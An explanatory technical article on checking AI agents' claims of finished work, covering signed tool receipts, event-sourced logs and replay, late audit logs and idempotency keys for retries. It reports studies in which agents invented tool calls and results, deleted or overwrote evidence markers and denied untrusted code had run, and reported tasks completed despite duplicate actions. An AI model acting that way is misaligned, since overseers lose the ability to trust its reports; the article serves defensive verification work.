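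1. The model asks for a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice. The runtime, the program that runs the model, carries it out.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with a unique number, the tool's name, the time, the duration, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names. The receipt also holds hashes of the tool's input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
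3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key.
4. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's number, but never the key.
5. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, a direct result, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. It cites a receipt number for each.
6. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded count and facts.

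If the model claims five emails and the receipt shows three, the claim is false. If the model cites a number that doesn't exist, it has invented the call. The signature is

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, number | tool | input hash | output hash | time),

where HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Basu writes that the signature also protects the count of results, but the printed formula leaves out both the count and the key facts. A checker who has kept the original output could still recompute them, because the formula does cover the output's hash.

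Basu tested the design on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, and 1,200 of the scenarios contained an error. NabaOS detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, 89.1% of wrong facts, 87.6% of wrong counts, 82.3% of inferences presented as facts and 78.4% of invented sources. Basu gives an overall rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their rates average about 87%. The false alarm rate was 4%, and the check added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers detected 45% of errors, with a false alarm rate of 12%.

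These rates may not carry over to real use. Basu put the errors into correct answers by hand, such as by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and real errors can be subtler. Part of the method also relies on the model to label its claims correctly. Models followed the labelling instruction in 85 to 92% of cases, and a model that labels its guesses as direct results can get some of them past the check. Where errors are rare, many flags would also be false alarms. If 2% of answers contained an error, fewer than a third of the flags would be correct, even at the stated 91%. That many false alarms is acceptable before an irreversible action if a flag only causes a short pause.

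The check for absence is also weak because it confirms "no emails found" whenever a search returns nothing, even if the search used a misspelt name. The receipt proves only that this particular search returned nothing, so the reader still has to decide whether it was the right search.

### Who should sign

In NabaOS the runtime signs the receipts, which works well for a file search that it runs itself. For a refund, the runtime only passes on the request, and the payment provider moves the money. The receipt then shows what the runtime sent and what reply it got, which is the "accepted" stage. Figuera adds that such receipts offer no protection if the company operating the agent is dishonest, since it controls the runtime and could forge them.

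In Figuera's own design, Sello, the provider signs the receipt with a key that the agent and its operator never hold. The provider encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. This adds only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time per call. The bigger obstacle is that providers have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A provider working with a dishonest operator could also sign a false receipt.

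Two designs from September and October 2026 offer narrower proof. In *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a receipt shows that a control program allowed or refused a particular action under a particular policy. The program stores its decision before the agent may proceed. Zhou states that the receipt doesn't prove that the action took place or that the records are complete. For example, when someone deleted the newest entries, the remaining log still passed its own check.

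Zhou's tests also show that a receipt with a valid signature can mislead. In five of 13 test cases, the checking software wrongly accepted a correctly signed receipt that contradicted the log entry it referred to, for instance on the decision or the time, because the software never compared those fields. Once Zhou added the five comparisons, all 13 cases gave the right result. Receipts can still be ambiguous, because the software rewrites each action in a standard form before taking its fingerprint. In one test, two commands that produced different output had the same standard form, so the receipt could not show which one the agent had asked for.

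An agent's answer may cite a real source and come with a genuine log even though the claim belongs to a different answer. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a receipt that ties together the exact words of the claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the ordered events that led to the answer. The receipt detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When the researchers moved a claim from one answer to another, checking a separate citation and log caught 18% of the swaps. Giving the citation and log the same run number raised this to 23%, and the joint receipt raised it to 99%. Evidence therefore needs a stronger identifier than a matching run number.

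Hu and colleagues assume that the program recording the events is honest. They also stress that an intact receipt doesn't show that the cited passage supports the claim. In a smaller test, their software rejected all 144 damaged receipts but accepted all 16 in which the claim merely shared enough words with its source. They use a separate check for support, and on 384 pairs of claims and passages, its best version accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims.

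### When the final state has lost the evidence

Inspecting only the result, without logs or receipts, can miss what happened along the way, as Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They gave agents built on 15 models a routine data task in a folder that also contained an untrusted program file. If that file's code ran, it left a harmless marker on the disk. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every change to the files.

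The untrusted code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 10 of the 62, the final workspace no longer held the evidence, because the agent had deleted the marker in six trials and overwritten it in four, but the outside log still had it. In one other trial, the code never ran, but the agent had put its own report at the marker's location, so it looked as if the code had run.

In 49 of the 62 trials, the agent finished without mentioning the problem. In three of the 13 reports that did mention it, the agent denied that the code had run, though the log for one of those trials showed 19 runs. The study used a single agent framework and only six trials per model, so its rates may not apply elsewhere. But a single trial with a deleted marker is enough to show that a clean final state doesn't prove the code never ran.

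A log proves what happened but can't show whether the result still holds. For the customer records in the earlier example, an entry from 14:03 can show that the archive received record 412. Someone may have removed the record since then, so deleting the original also requires checking the archive itself.

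## How does an event-sourced system check a report by rebuilding the state?

An event-sourced system records every change to its data as an event in a log and computes its current state from those events. To check a report of "done", a program can recompute the state from the log and compare it with what the agent claimed. This works only if every change goes through the log and the agent cannot write the events itself.

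### State as a calculation

Event sourcing, as Fowler originally described it, requires every change to the data to start from an event. An operator can then delete the current state and rebuild it by rerunning the events, or stop partway to see an earlier state. If another program edits the database directly, rerunning the events will no longer reproduce the current data.

*CQRS Documents*, Young's early guide to building event-sourced systems, illustrates the idea with a bank ledger. A deposit of $10,000, a check for $4,000, $3 for coffee, $5 for internet access and another deposit of $1,000 leave a balance of $6,992. The bank can print the balance next to each entry, but anyone who doubts it can add up the changes again.

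A log kept alongside a database can stop matching it without anyone noticing. Young (2021), in *Transcript of Greg Young's Talk at Code on the Beach 2014*, asked programmers who had an audit log which of them could prove it was correct. If a bank instead calculates a customer's balance from the log, a lost entry changes the balance, and the customer may well complain.

In general, if eₙ is the nth event and f is the rule for applying one event to a state, then

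S₀ = the empty state,

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ).

For the ledger, f adds each entry's amount to the balance. Programmers call this kind of calculation a fold, and running it over an existing log is replay.

Replaying a long log takes time, so many systems save a snapshot of the state after some event m. To get Sₙ from the snapshot, the program applies only events m + 1 to n. Young puts the speedup at one to two orders of magnitude. However, an error in a snapshot carries over into every state computed from it. A full replay is safer before an irreversible action, and it takes almost no time for a log of a few thousand events.

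Young also separates commands, which the system may refuse, from events, which have already happened. "Add two pairs of socks" is a command, while "added two pairs of socks" is an event. An agent's status report is neither. If the system logs the agent's statement "I copied record 412" as a copy event, the rebuilt state will match the report whether or not the record was copied.

### Replaying the customer records

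To check the report that all 1,000 customer records are in the archive, the program needs each record's identifier and a fingerprint of its content. Both should come from the original database, because a list supplied by the agent could omit the records that it forgot. The check then works as follows:

```
check_and_delete(originals, log, log_is_complete):
    n = number of the last event in the log
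    archive = empty table

    for each event from 1 to n, in order:
        if event is "copied":
            archive[event.record] = event.fingerprint
        if event is "copy failed" and no copy is listed:
            archive[event.record] = "failed"
        if event is "removed":
            archive[event.record] = "removed"

    for each record in originals:
        found = archive[record.id], or "nothing" if no entry exists
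        if found == record.fingerprint:
            verdict = confirmed
        else if found == "nothing" and not log_is_complete:
            verdict = undetermined
        else:
            verdict = contradicted

        if verdict == confirmed: delete the original
        else: keep the original and list its identifier
```

The first loop is the fold, and the second compares its result with the claim. Suppose the replay finds 997 copies, with identifiers 208, 563 and 871 missing.

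| Record | What the log contains | Verdict | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 997 records, including 412 | a copy event with the right fingerprint | confirmed | deleted |
| 563 | a "copy failed" event | contradicted | kept |
| 208 and 871 | no event | undetermined | kept |

Record 563 makes the agent's report false, but 997 deletions can still go ahead. A single verdict for the whole batch would have blocked them all. If the designers know that the log is complete, the verdict for records 208 and 871 also becomes "contradicted".

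Otherwise, the two missing events are weak evidence that the copying failed. If a log loses three copy events in every thousand, a flawless job of a thousand copies leaves 997 events on average. The easiest remedy is to copy records 208 and 871 again and repeat the check.

The program compares identifiers because the total can be correct even if some records weren't copied. If the software copied three records twice and missed three others, the log would still contain 1,000 copy events. A check that only counted events would approve deleting three records that have no copy.

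The verdicts hold only for the log up to event n, so the deletion command also needs a condition that blocks it if the relevant part of the log has changed.

### Read copies that lag behind

A log is awkward to search. In Young's example, finding all users whose first name is Greg would require rebuilding every user. Systems therefore keep read copies, tables computed from the log and arranged for quick lookup. The event store sends out each new event, and the programs that maintain the read copies apply it. Separating the part of a system that makes changes from the part that answers questions is called CQRS (Command Query Responsibility Segregation).

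Updating the read copies takes time, and Fowler notes that they can be out of step with the main system and with each other. Suppose a read copy lists the archived customer records but is 50 events behind. It may omit up to 50 records that have already been copied, and the agent may copy them again, which does little harm. But if one of those 50 events removed record 412 from the archive, the read copy still lists that record as archived. A check that relies on this list would approve deleting the original, which is now the only copy.

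One solution is to check the log itself, as the pseudocode does. Another is to have the read copy store the number of the last event it has applied. The checker notes the number of the last event in the log, n, then waits until the read copy has reached at least n. If it doesn't get there within a set time, the verdict is "undetermined".

### One change, two writes

The archive's software has to store each record and log the copy event. If it does this in two separate writes, a crash between them leaves one without the other. A missing event does little harm, because the check keeps the original, but an event without a stored record is dangerous, because the check confirms a copy that doesn't exist.

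Young describes the same gap between saving a change in a database and sending a message about it to other systems. If the program saves the change first and crashes before sending the message, the other systems never receive it. If it sends the message first, they may receive a message about a change that was never saved. A two-phase commit, in which both systems must agree before either one commits, closes the gap. But it can add a lot of overhead, and it usually means writing the event to disk twice.

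Young's alternative gives every stored event a sequence number, and a second program later works through the events in order and sends the messages. Programmers now call this the outbox pattern. In an ordinary database, the program saves the changed data and the outgoing event in a single transaction, so either both are saved or neither is. A relay program then reads the table of outgoing events and sends them. If the relay crashes after sending an event but before recording that it did, it sends the event again when it restarts, so receivers have to recognise repeated events by their identifiers.

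An outbox doesn't help with an action outside the database, because no database transaction can include a bank transfer or the movement of a valve. The system must log such an action either before or after taking it. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Amazon for running AI agents, a single program writes each agent's log. It stores the record of an action before starting it, so after a crash the log contains every action that may have begun.

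Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, however, that carrying out an action and recording its result are still separate operations. If a crash happens between them, the outside provider has to reconcile the call, or the system has to retry it in a way that is safe to repeat. A check should therefore look for two events, one logged before the action and one after it. If the log contains only the first, the verdict is "undetermined".

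### Replay and the outside world

Some of the events may have triggered emails or payments, and a replay without safeguards would send them again. To prevent this, Fowler routes all contact with other systems through a gateway that sends nothing during a replay. The gateway may also need to store the answers to outside queries. If the system processed an event on 5 December using that day's exchange rate, a replay on 20 December must use the same rate. AI agents often run without protection against repeated effects. A survey in *ACRFence* (2026) found that none of 12 major agent frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

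The result of a replay also depends on the program that applies the events, which programmers change over time. Fowler considers this useful for correcting errors, because a replay with corrected code produces the state the system should have had. In a check, however, a change can lead to a wrong verdict. If a new version of the archive's software writes "archived" instead of "copied", an older checker will find no new copies. A checker should therefore stop at an unknown type of event rather than skip it, since the event could also be a removal.

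Young used replay to look for unintended changes of this kind. Every week, he reran all the commands his system had ever processed and compared the resulting log with the previous week's. Any unexpected difference pointed to a possible error in the new code.

Even a correct replay covers only what the log contains. Rhodes and Kang (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Proof of Execution*, which describes a design from their company, AlphaBitCore. In their system, every action an agent proposes goes through a gateway, which allows or denies it. A recorder signs the events and links them with hashes, and a validator checks the finished log against a fixed set of rules. One rule is that no change may result from a denied action.

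Suppose the gateway denies a stock order and the order goes through anyway. The validator rejects the log if it contains the order. But if the order reached the broker by another route and nobody recorded it, the log breaks no rule and the validator accepts it. Rhodes and Kang therefore assume that the log contains every effect within the system's boundary, and their security proof includes a separate term for the probability that this assumption fails. Access control reduces that probability, though cryptography does not. If only one component holds the passwords needed to make changes, no other program can make an unrecorded change.

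For the customer records, this means only the archive's own software should be able to add or remove archived records. If an administrator can also delete files directly from the archive's disk, a replay will still show records that no longer exist.

### ESAA: the agent proposes, a program records

The design that dos Santos Filho presents in *ESAA* (2026) applies event sourcing to AI agents that write software. ESAA stands for Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents. The agent has no direct write access to the project or the log, and each piece of work goes through five steps:

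1. The agent returns a structured message that contains proposed file changes or describes a problem.
2. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, checks the message against a fixed format and the rules for that kind of task. If the message breaks them, the orchestrator rejects it and logs the rejection.
3. The orchestrator writes the accepted changes to the project's files and adds events to the log.
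4. It recomputes the project's task list from the log and stores the list together with its hash.
5. A verification program replays the log, hashes the resulting task list and compares this hash with the stored one.

Before hashing, the program puts the data into a standard form, for example by sorting the field names, so that the same task list always produces the same hash. A mismatch shows that the stored hash is not the hash of the state rebuilt from the log.

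A match does not prove that the stored task list is accurate. The hash covers the list, which contains each task's status and the names of its files, but not the contents of those files. If the log contains a false "done", the replay reproduces it and the hashes match. The published pseudocode also compares the new hash only with the stored hash and never rehashes the stored task list, so the verification would still pass if someone edited that list by hand and left the old hash in place.

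ESAA also never allows a completed task to return to an unfinished state. If someone later finds a defect, a problem report opens a new task for the correction. This preserves the history, but a task that an agent falsely reported as done keeps the status "done". A check before an irreversible step therefore has to examine any later problem reports as well as the task's status.

### What the two ESAA case studies show

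In the first case study, a combination of AI coding tools built a simple one-page website in nine tasks, which produced 49 events. In the second, four agents worked for about 15 hours on a clinical dashboard with audio transcription and produced 86 events. The verification succeeded in both. The case studies support dos Santos Filho's conclusion that the design is technically feasible. They also suggest that it needs little storage, since the log of 86 events took up about 15 kilobytes.

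The two projects provide almost no evidence about how well ESAA detects false reports. The orchestrator rejected no messages in either one, and nobody inserted false reports to see whether the system would stop them. The second project was also unfinished, with 31 of its 50 tasks done. Its log contains only 30 completion events, so one task may already have been complete when the log began.

The second project's log is also weaker evidence than the first's. Dos Santos Filho cut the event types from 15 to five and stopped logging file writes separately, reasoning that they can be inferred when an agent claims a task and then completes it. But that inference assumes that a completed task had its files written, which is what a check is supposed to establish. In one entry, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a task 26 seconds after claiming it, with the acceptance result "Rules documented: true". The entry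 doesn't show whether anyone else tested this.

dos Santos Filho has since published two variants. *ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) adapts the design to security audits of program code. An agent must claim a task before starting work on it, and must state what status it believes the task has. If this differs from the status in the log, the orchestrator rejects the message before it can affect the state. This would prevent an agent with outdated information from completing a task that another agent had taken over. The paper contains a plan for testing the system but no results.

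*ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) keeps a shared record of conversations so that one coding agent can take over from another. Its case study had 570 events, 562 of them conversation turns. The software captures the visible text but not the tool calls, so the log can prove that an agent said "the tests pass" but not that it ran any tests. Users are not supposed to edit the read copies by hand, but the software has no hash chain and cannot yet rebuild all of the copies from scratch and verify the result by hash.

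### A log that drives the agent

ActiveGraph, which Nakajima describes in *The Log is the Agent* (2026), also uses the log to control what happens next. Small programs called behaviours run when particular changes occur in the state. A behaviour may call a language model or a tool, and it adds its results to the log as new events. These events can trigger other behaviours, so the system needs no central program to assign the steps.

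A language model can give different responses to the same request, which would normally make an exact replay impossible. ActiveGraph therefore stores every model and tool response with a hash of the request that produced it. During a replay, a behaviour that makes the same request receives the stored response, and the system makes no new call. In strict mode, the system runs the behaviours again and compares the new events with the old ones one by one. It stops at the first difference, which might occur, for example, because a behaviour read the computer's clock.

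Nakajima demonstrates this with research on three fictional investment targets. One run produced 671 events, including records of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run produced an identical log. Both runs used prerecorded responses, so the match shows that the software is consistent, but not how agents behave with live models. The log also links each statement in the final memos to its origin. For the claim that one company's quarterly revenue grew by 28%, a reader can find the source document, the behaviour that extracted the figure and the model request behind it.

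These links help a person find the source of a false report, but a strict replay doesn't detect that it's false. If a tool wrongly returned "copied", the replay uses the same result and reaches the same wrong state. Nakajima also points out that a tool that changes the outside world still does so on its first run. The system has no snapshots yet, so rebuilding the state from a log of a million events requires replaying all of them. The paper doesn't measure how well agents perform their tasks.

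ESAA and ActiveGraph both compute their state from a log. ESAA's orchestrator tests every proposal before it changes a file, so a designer could add the check on the customer records at that point. But in ActiveGraph, a behaviour can call a tool as soon as a matching event appears, so a designer would have to write a behaviour that checks each customer record and a deletion tool that accepts only the identifiers that behaviour has confirmed.

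## What should a system do when an expected event is late or missing?

When the checking program replayed the log of the customer records, it found no event for records 208 and 871. If the archive never received them, they need to be copied again. If it stored them without logging the copies, checking the archive is enough to confirm they are there. If the events exist but haven't reached the checking program yet, the system only has to wait. The log looks the same in all three cases, so a system needs either extra signals to tell them apart or a rule for what to do when it can't.

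Some events never reach a log. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a bug in one of Microsoft's monitoring programs began disrupting log uploads on 2 September 2024. Microsoft detected the problem three days later, but needed two more weeks for a partial workaround and could not recover some of the data. The affected logs included sign-ins to Entra, Microsoft's login service, so a missing sign-in record from that period is poor evidence that nobody signed in.

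### Telling late events from missing ones

Every event has an event time, when it happened, and an arrival time, when the checker can first read it. Record 412 was copied at 14:03, but the event may not arrive until 14:09. Events can also arrive out of order. CloudTrail is the audit log of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* states that the log's files are not an ordered trace of the calls. When an event from 14:05 arrives, events from 14:03 may therefore still be missing.

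A collector can turn a late event into a missing one if it asks only for events newer than the newest one it has. Suppose it polls the log every ten minutes, and at 14:10 its newest event is from 14:07. An event from 14:06 becomes readable at 14:11, but the 14:20 poll asks only for events after 14:07, so the collector never retrieves it. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* describes a remedy. The security company's collectors deliberately read the log with a delay, often in several streams with different delays.

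Programs that process streams of events use a watermark to decide when to treat an event as missing. A watermark is a point in event time up to which the program assumes all events have arrived. If it trails the clock by 20 minutes, at 14:30 the checker treats the log as complete up to 14:10, so the absence of a copy event expected at 14:03 counts as evidence that the copy didn't happen. A longer lag catches more late events but delays every verdict. The lag is usually an estimate from past delays, so an event can still arrive after the watermark has passed its timestamp. The checker can then correct its verdict, but it can't restore a record deleted in the meantime.

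Sequence numbers can reveal that a particular event is missing. If the archive's software numbers its events without skipping any, and the checker has events 1 to 400 and 402 to 998, then event 401 exists and the checker should wait for it or fetch it. But the numbers show no gap if the software copied a record and crashed before writing the event, or if the newest events are missing, because no higher number has arrived.

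Heartbeats help with the newest events. A heartbeat is a short message that the logger sends at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened, and can include the last event number used. Suppose a heartbeat at 14:30 gives 998 as the last number, and the checker has all 998 events, 997 for successful copies and one for the failed copy of record 563. Then no event is still on its way, so records 208 and 871 were either not copied or copied without an event. If the heartbeats stop, the logger may have failed, and a missing event is no longer evidence that a record wasn't copied. Before the 2003 blackout in North America, control-room operators did not know that their alarm software had stopped working.

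### How late cloud audit logs can be

Companies that run agents on cloud services can check reports against the provider's audit log, but the major providers state typical delays without guaranteeing them. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about 5 minutes, while *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* says events typically arrive within 15 minutes. The other figures below come from AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*, Microsoft's *Data ingestion time* and *Search the audit log*, and Google's *Data retention and lag times*.

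| Log | Stated delay |
|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | about 5 minutes on average, typically within 15 |
| Access logs of S3, AWS's file storage | a few hours for most records |
| Microsoft Azure resource and activity logs | 30 seconds to 20 minutes |
| Microsoft 365 audit log, core services | typically 60 to 90 minutes |
| Google Workspace, administrator and Gmail events | a couple of minutes |
| Google Workspace, Calendar events | tens of minutes, sometimes a couple of hours |
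| Google Workspace, completion of a data export | up to many days for large exports |

Google adds that some events may take longer than stated and that, in rare cases, an event may never appear. AWS says that S3 access records can arrive late, twice or not at all, and that they are not meant to be a complete record of requests. Logs are especially unreliable just after they are turned on. S3 may not record some requests during the first hour, and Microsoft says Entra's activity logs can take up to three days to first appear in its analysis tool.

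Using a different log can help. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, CloudTrail also records operations on stored files and delivers those events every 5 minutes, for a fee. If the customer archive is in S3, the fee may be worth paying before a deletion.

A typical delay doesn't show how many events arrive very late, so operators have to measure that themselves. Yelp's *S3 server access logs at scale* (2025) reports that less than 0.001% of records arrived more than a couple of days late, though some took nine days. Such a measurement leaves out records that never arrive, so an operator also needs a count of records at the source. Salesforce's *Our journey to a near perfect log pipeline* defines completeness as the number of records that reached the final store divided by the number its applications produced. The company aimed for 99.999%, with a maximum delay of five days.

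### The chance that the work was done anyway

With these two measurements, a system can calculate how likely it is that an action happened even though no event has arrived. As before, let h be the chance that the action happened, judged before checking the log, and let k be the log completeness. Let F be the share of logged events that arrive within t, the time since the action. F starts near 0 and rises towards 1 as t grows.

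If the action happened, its event has arrived by time t with probability k × F, because the system must have logged it and delivered it in time. The chance that the action happened and its event is still missing is therefore h × (1 − k × F). If the action didn't happen, which has probability 1 − h, there is no event either, assuming that the log contains no false entries. The chance u that the action happened, given that no event has arrived, is the first of these probabilities divided by their sum:

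u = h × (1 − k × F) / (h × (1 − k × F) + 1 − h).

Once every logged event has had time to arrive, F is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a log that has stopped changing.

Suppose h is 90% and k is 99%. When half of all logged events would have arrived (F = 0.5), u is still about 82%, only slightly down from 90%. At F = 0.99, u is about 15%, and at F = 0.999 it is about 9%. Further waiting barely lowers u, because it never falls below about 8%. The remaining 8% comes from actions the log never records, and only a more complete log or a different source can reduce it.

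The formula assumes that delays are independent, but an outage delays all events at once. If the heartbeats stopped before the action, F is effectively 0 however long the checker has waited, and u stays at 90%. A checker should therefore look at the heartbeats before using the formula.

### When to act without the event

Whether u is high enough or low enough to act depends on what the next step does. Consider deleting an original record. Let B be the gain from the deletion if a copy exists, and L the loss if it doesn't. On average, deletion brings u × B − (1 − u) × L, so it is better than leaving the record alone when

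1 − u < B / (B + L).

The left side is the chance that nobody made the copy. If storing an original costs one cent and losing it costs $100, the limit is about 0.01%.

For a repeated payment, B is the gain if the first payment failed, and L is the loss if it went through and the payee now has the money twice. Repeating the payment brings (1 − u) × B − u × L on average, so it is better than doing nothing when

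u < B / (B + L).

The limit has the same form, but the probability on the left is now the chance that the work *was* done. The longer an event is missing, the weaker the case for deleting an original and the stronger the case for repeating a payment.

If a missing $80 refund costs the shop $10 in complaints and a duplicate costs $90, including staff time, sending the refund again is worthwhile only when u, the probability that it already went through, is below 10%. Suppose that h, the probability before checking the log, is 90%, and that k, the share of refunds the log eventually records, is 99%. If half of those records would have arrived by now (F = 0.5), u is 82% and repeating the refund would be a serious mistake. At F = 0.999, u is 9% and repeating it is just worthwhile. If the log recorded only 90% of refunds, u would never fall below 47%, and no amount of waiting would justify a second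 refund.

Suppose that earlier jobs copied 999 of every 1,000 records and that the log keeps 997 of every 1,000 copy events. If the copy event for record 208 is still missing after all events have had time to arrive, there is about a 25% chance that the archive doesn't have the record, which is about 2,500 times the limit for deletion. Even before anyone checks the log, the chance of a failed copy is 0.1%, already ten times the limit. A missing event can only raise that chance, so the program should not delete record 208 or record 871 until it finds evidence of a copy.

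Copying the two records again costs perhaps a hundredth of a cent if the second copy overwrites the first, and a successful copy saves one cent of storage. The limit for repeating the copy is then 99%, well above 75%, so the program should repeat it. Record 563 needs no such calculation, because its event shows that the copy failed. The program should copy all three records again and confirm the new copies before deleting the originals.

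Both formulas compare acting with doing nothing. Often the system has a third option, such as looking in the archive, and if that costs less than a cent, it is better than relying on a probability.

### Why a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

An agent faces the same problem when it sends a request and gets no reply. A timeout means only that the agent's software stopped waiting. The service may never have carried out the request, it may have carried it out but the reply was lost, or it may still be working on it.

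Looking up the result doesn't always help. In Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, an agent's request times out and a lookup returns "not found". This result fits a request that failed, one that is still running, and one that finished but isn't visible yet. The number of effects, such as refunds, depends on what the agent does next:

| Agent's next step | First request failed | First request still running | First request finished but not yet visible |
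|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat without a valid key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a system repeats a request with the original key, the service recognises the repeat and doesn't act twice. In the RetryBench study, Liu and colleagues consider a repeat justified only if the provider guarantees that a second request with the same key will have no further effect, or if there is proof that the first request ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. They count any other repeat as an error, even if it does no harm.

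### Query before retry

A common precaution is to check the actual state before repeating anything. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built it into a program that sits between an agent and its tools:

1. The program sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes this on to the agent.
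3. If the outcome is ambiguous, it waits briefly and then tests whether the intended result exists. The test returns "true", "false" or "unknown".
4. On "true", it reports success. On "false", it sends the request again with the same key. On "unknown", it waits and tests again.

The test has to cover the whole result. For an invoice, it compares the invoice number and the amount, because a row can exist with some of its fields missing.

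Mansoor and colleagues tried this with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks with artificial faults. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% for activating a customer account and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline agent had instructions to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Each combination of task, fault level and method also had only 25 runs.

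In a separate test, checking without ever retrying did about as well as the full method. It completed 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the full method, and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 28%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

If the result is still "unknown" when the attempts run out, the published algorithm returns "failure", which is a false non-completion if the request took effect. With the single retry that the experiment allowed, the algorithm as printed returns "failure" even when the retry succeeds, because it never reads the retry's reply. Returning "undetermined" would be safer.

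### The limit of checking

If a request can remain in progress indefinitely, no amount of checking can show that it is safe to repeat. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases. In one, the first refund request has been lost, and in the other, it is still in progress and will take effect later. Until it does, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. An agent that eventually repeats the lost request will therefore also repeat the delayed one if the delay is long enough, and the customer will get two refunds. An agent that never repeats a request avoids this, but a customer whose request was lost never gets the refund.

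After a request times out, h in the formula for u should be the chance that the request has taken effect or still will, and F should include the service's processing time as well as the log's delay.

Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. Li classes six of the models as frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was missing, these six caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request was still in progress, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, and the rates were higher without that sentence.

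Waiting before the check works only if the delay has a known limit. Li compared several waiting times under a fixed delay of 90 seconds and under one that varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once.

| Method | Fixed delay | Variable delay | Average simulated time with variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
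| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Software attaches a key to every request | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The exact percentages depend on the delays Li chose. But any finite wait fails for requests that take longer, so it helps when a service documents its maximum processing time, which users can't work out for themselves.

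### How idempotency keys work, and how they fail

The agent's software creates a key for one intended action, such as "refund for order 5512", stores the key and sends it with every attempt. The service saves the key with the result. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which a tool that receives a repeated key returns the stored first result instead of acting again. The agent can therefore retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt.

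When Li changed the simulated services so that every request could carry a key, duplicates from requests still in progress fell from 61% to 9% of runs for the four models tested. Keys also reduced duplicates from 74% to 7% when the network delivered one request twice, a fault that causes no error message and so gives the agent no prompt to check.

The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Li found no duplicates in 432 repeats with the original key. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, and both led to a duplicate.

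Agents can also pick the wrong key. In the RetryBench study, the prompt contained a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered correctly in 10 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time. Since wording can have such an effect, ordinary software should store the key and attach it, so that the agent never has to choose.

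The way the software creates the key can also cause errors. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If the software recalculates the key for a retry that falls into the next interval, the service treats the retry as a new request. If a customer is owed two identical refunds within one interval, the service pays only one. A key based on the order and the particular refund avoids both errors.

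*Agent-First Tool API* keeps idempotency keys for 24 hours by default, after which the same request takes effect again. Yelp's slowest log records took nine days to arrive, so a system that waits for the log before retrying can easily still be waiting when the key expires. The system has to retry before the key expires, or wait until someone has established that the first attempt failed and can no longer take effect.

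A key is useless unless the service supports it. In Li's original set of services, only two of the eleven kinds of request that needed a key accepted one. Automatic retries are dangerous without that support. When Li added a typical client program that automatically resends failed requests, the share of runs without duplicates or omissions fell from 72% to 50%, because the program repeated requests before the model received any sign of a problem.

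### What to do while the outcome is unknown

If a system has no key and no event, it can still wait, query the source, ask a person or do part of the work.

| Option | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the event | delay | the event was never logged |
| Query the source | one request, and the access rights to make it | the source shows old data, or the request is still in progress |
| Ask a person | staff time and a longer delay | the person sees only the same incomplete data, or doesn't answer |
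| Act partially | extra work for the remaining cases | the task can't be divided |

Querying the source usually comes first because it takes little effort, but it can give false confidence. In Li's tests, frontier models caused duplicates in about 30% of faulty runs when they could look up the result of a request that had no key. Without a lookup, the rate was 13%, because the agents asked a person in 87% of those runs. In another test, Li added software described as checking before any repeat. When requests were still in progress, GPT-6 Sol then asked for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

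The operator in these tests was simulated, knew the true outcome and answered within 15 minutes. A real operator may have to phone the bank or look at the valve. They need to know which action is in doubt, what the agent has already checked and when a decision is due. The software should ask the operator itself, because agents often don't. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

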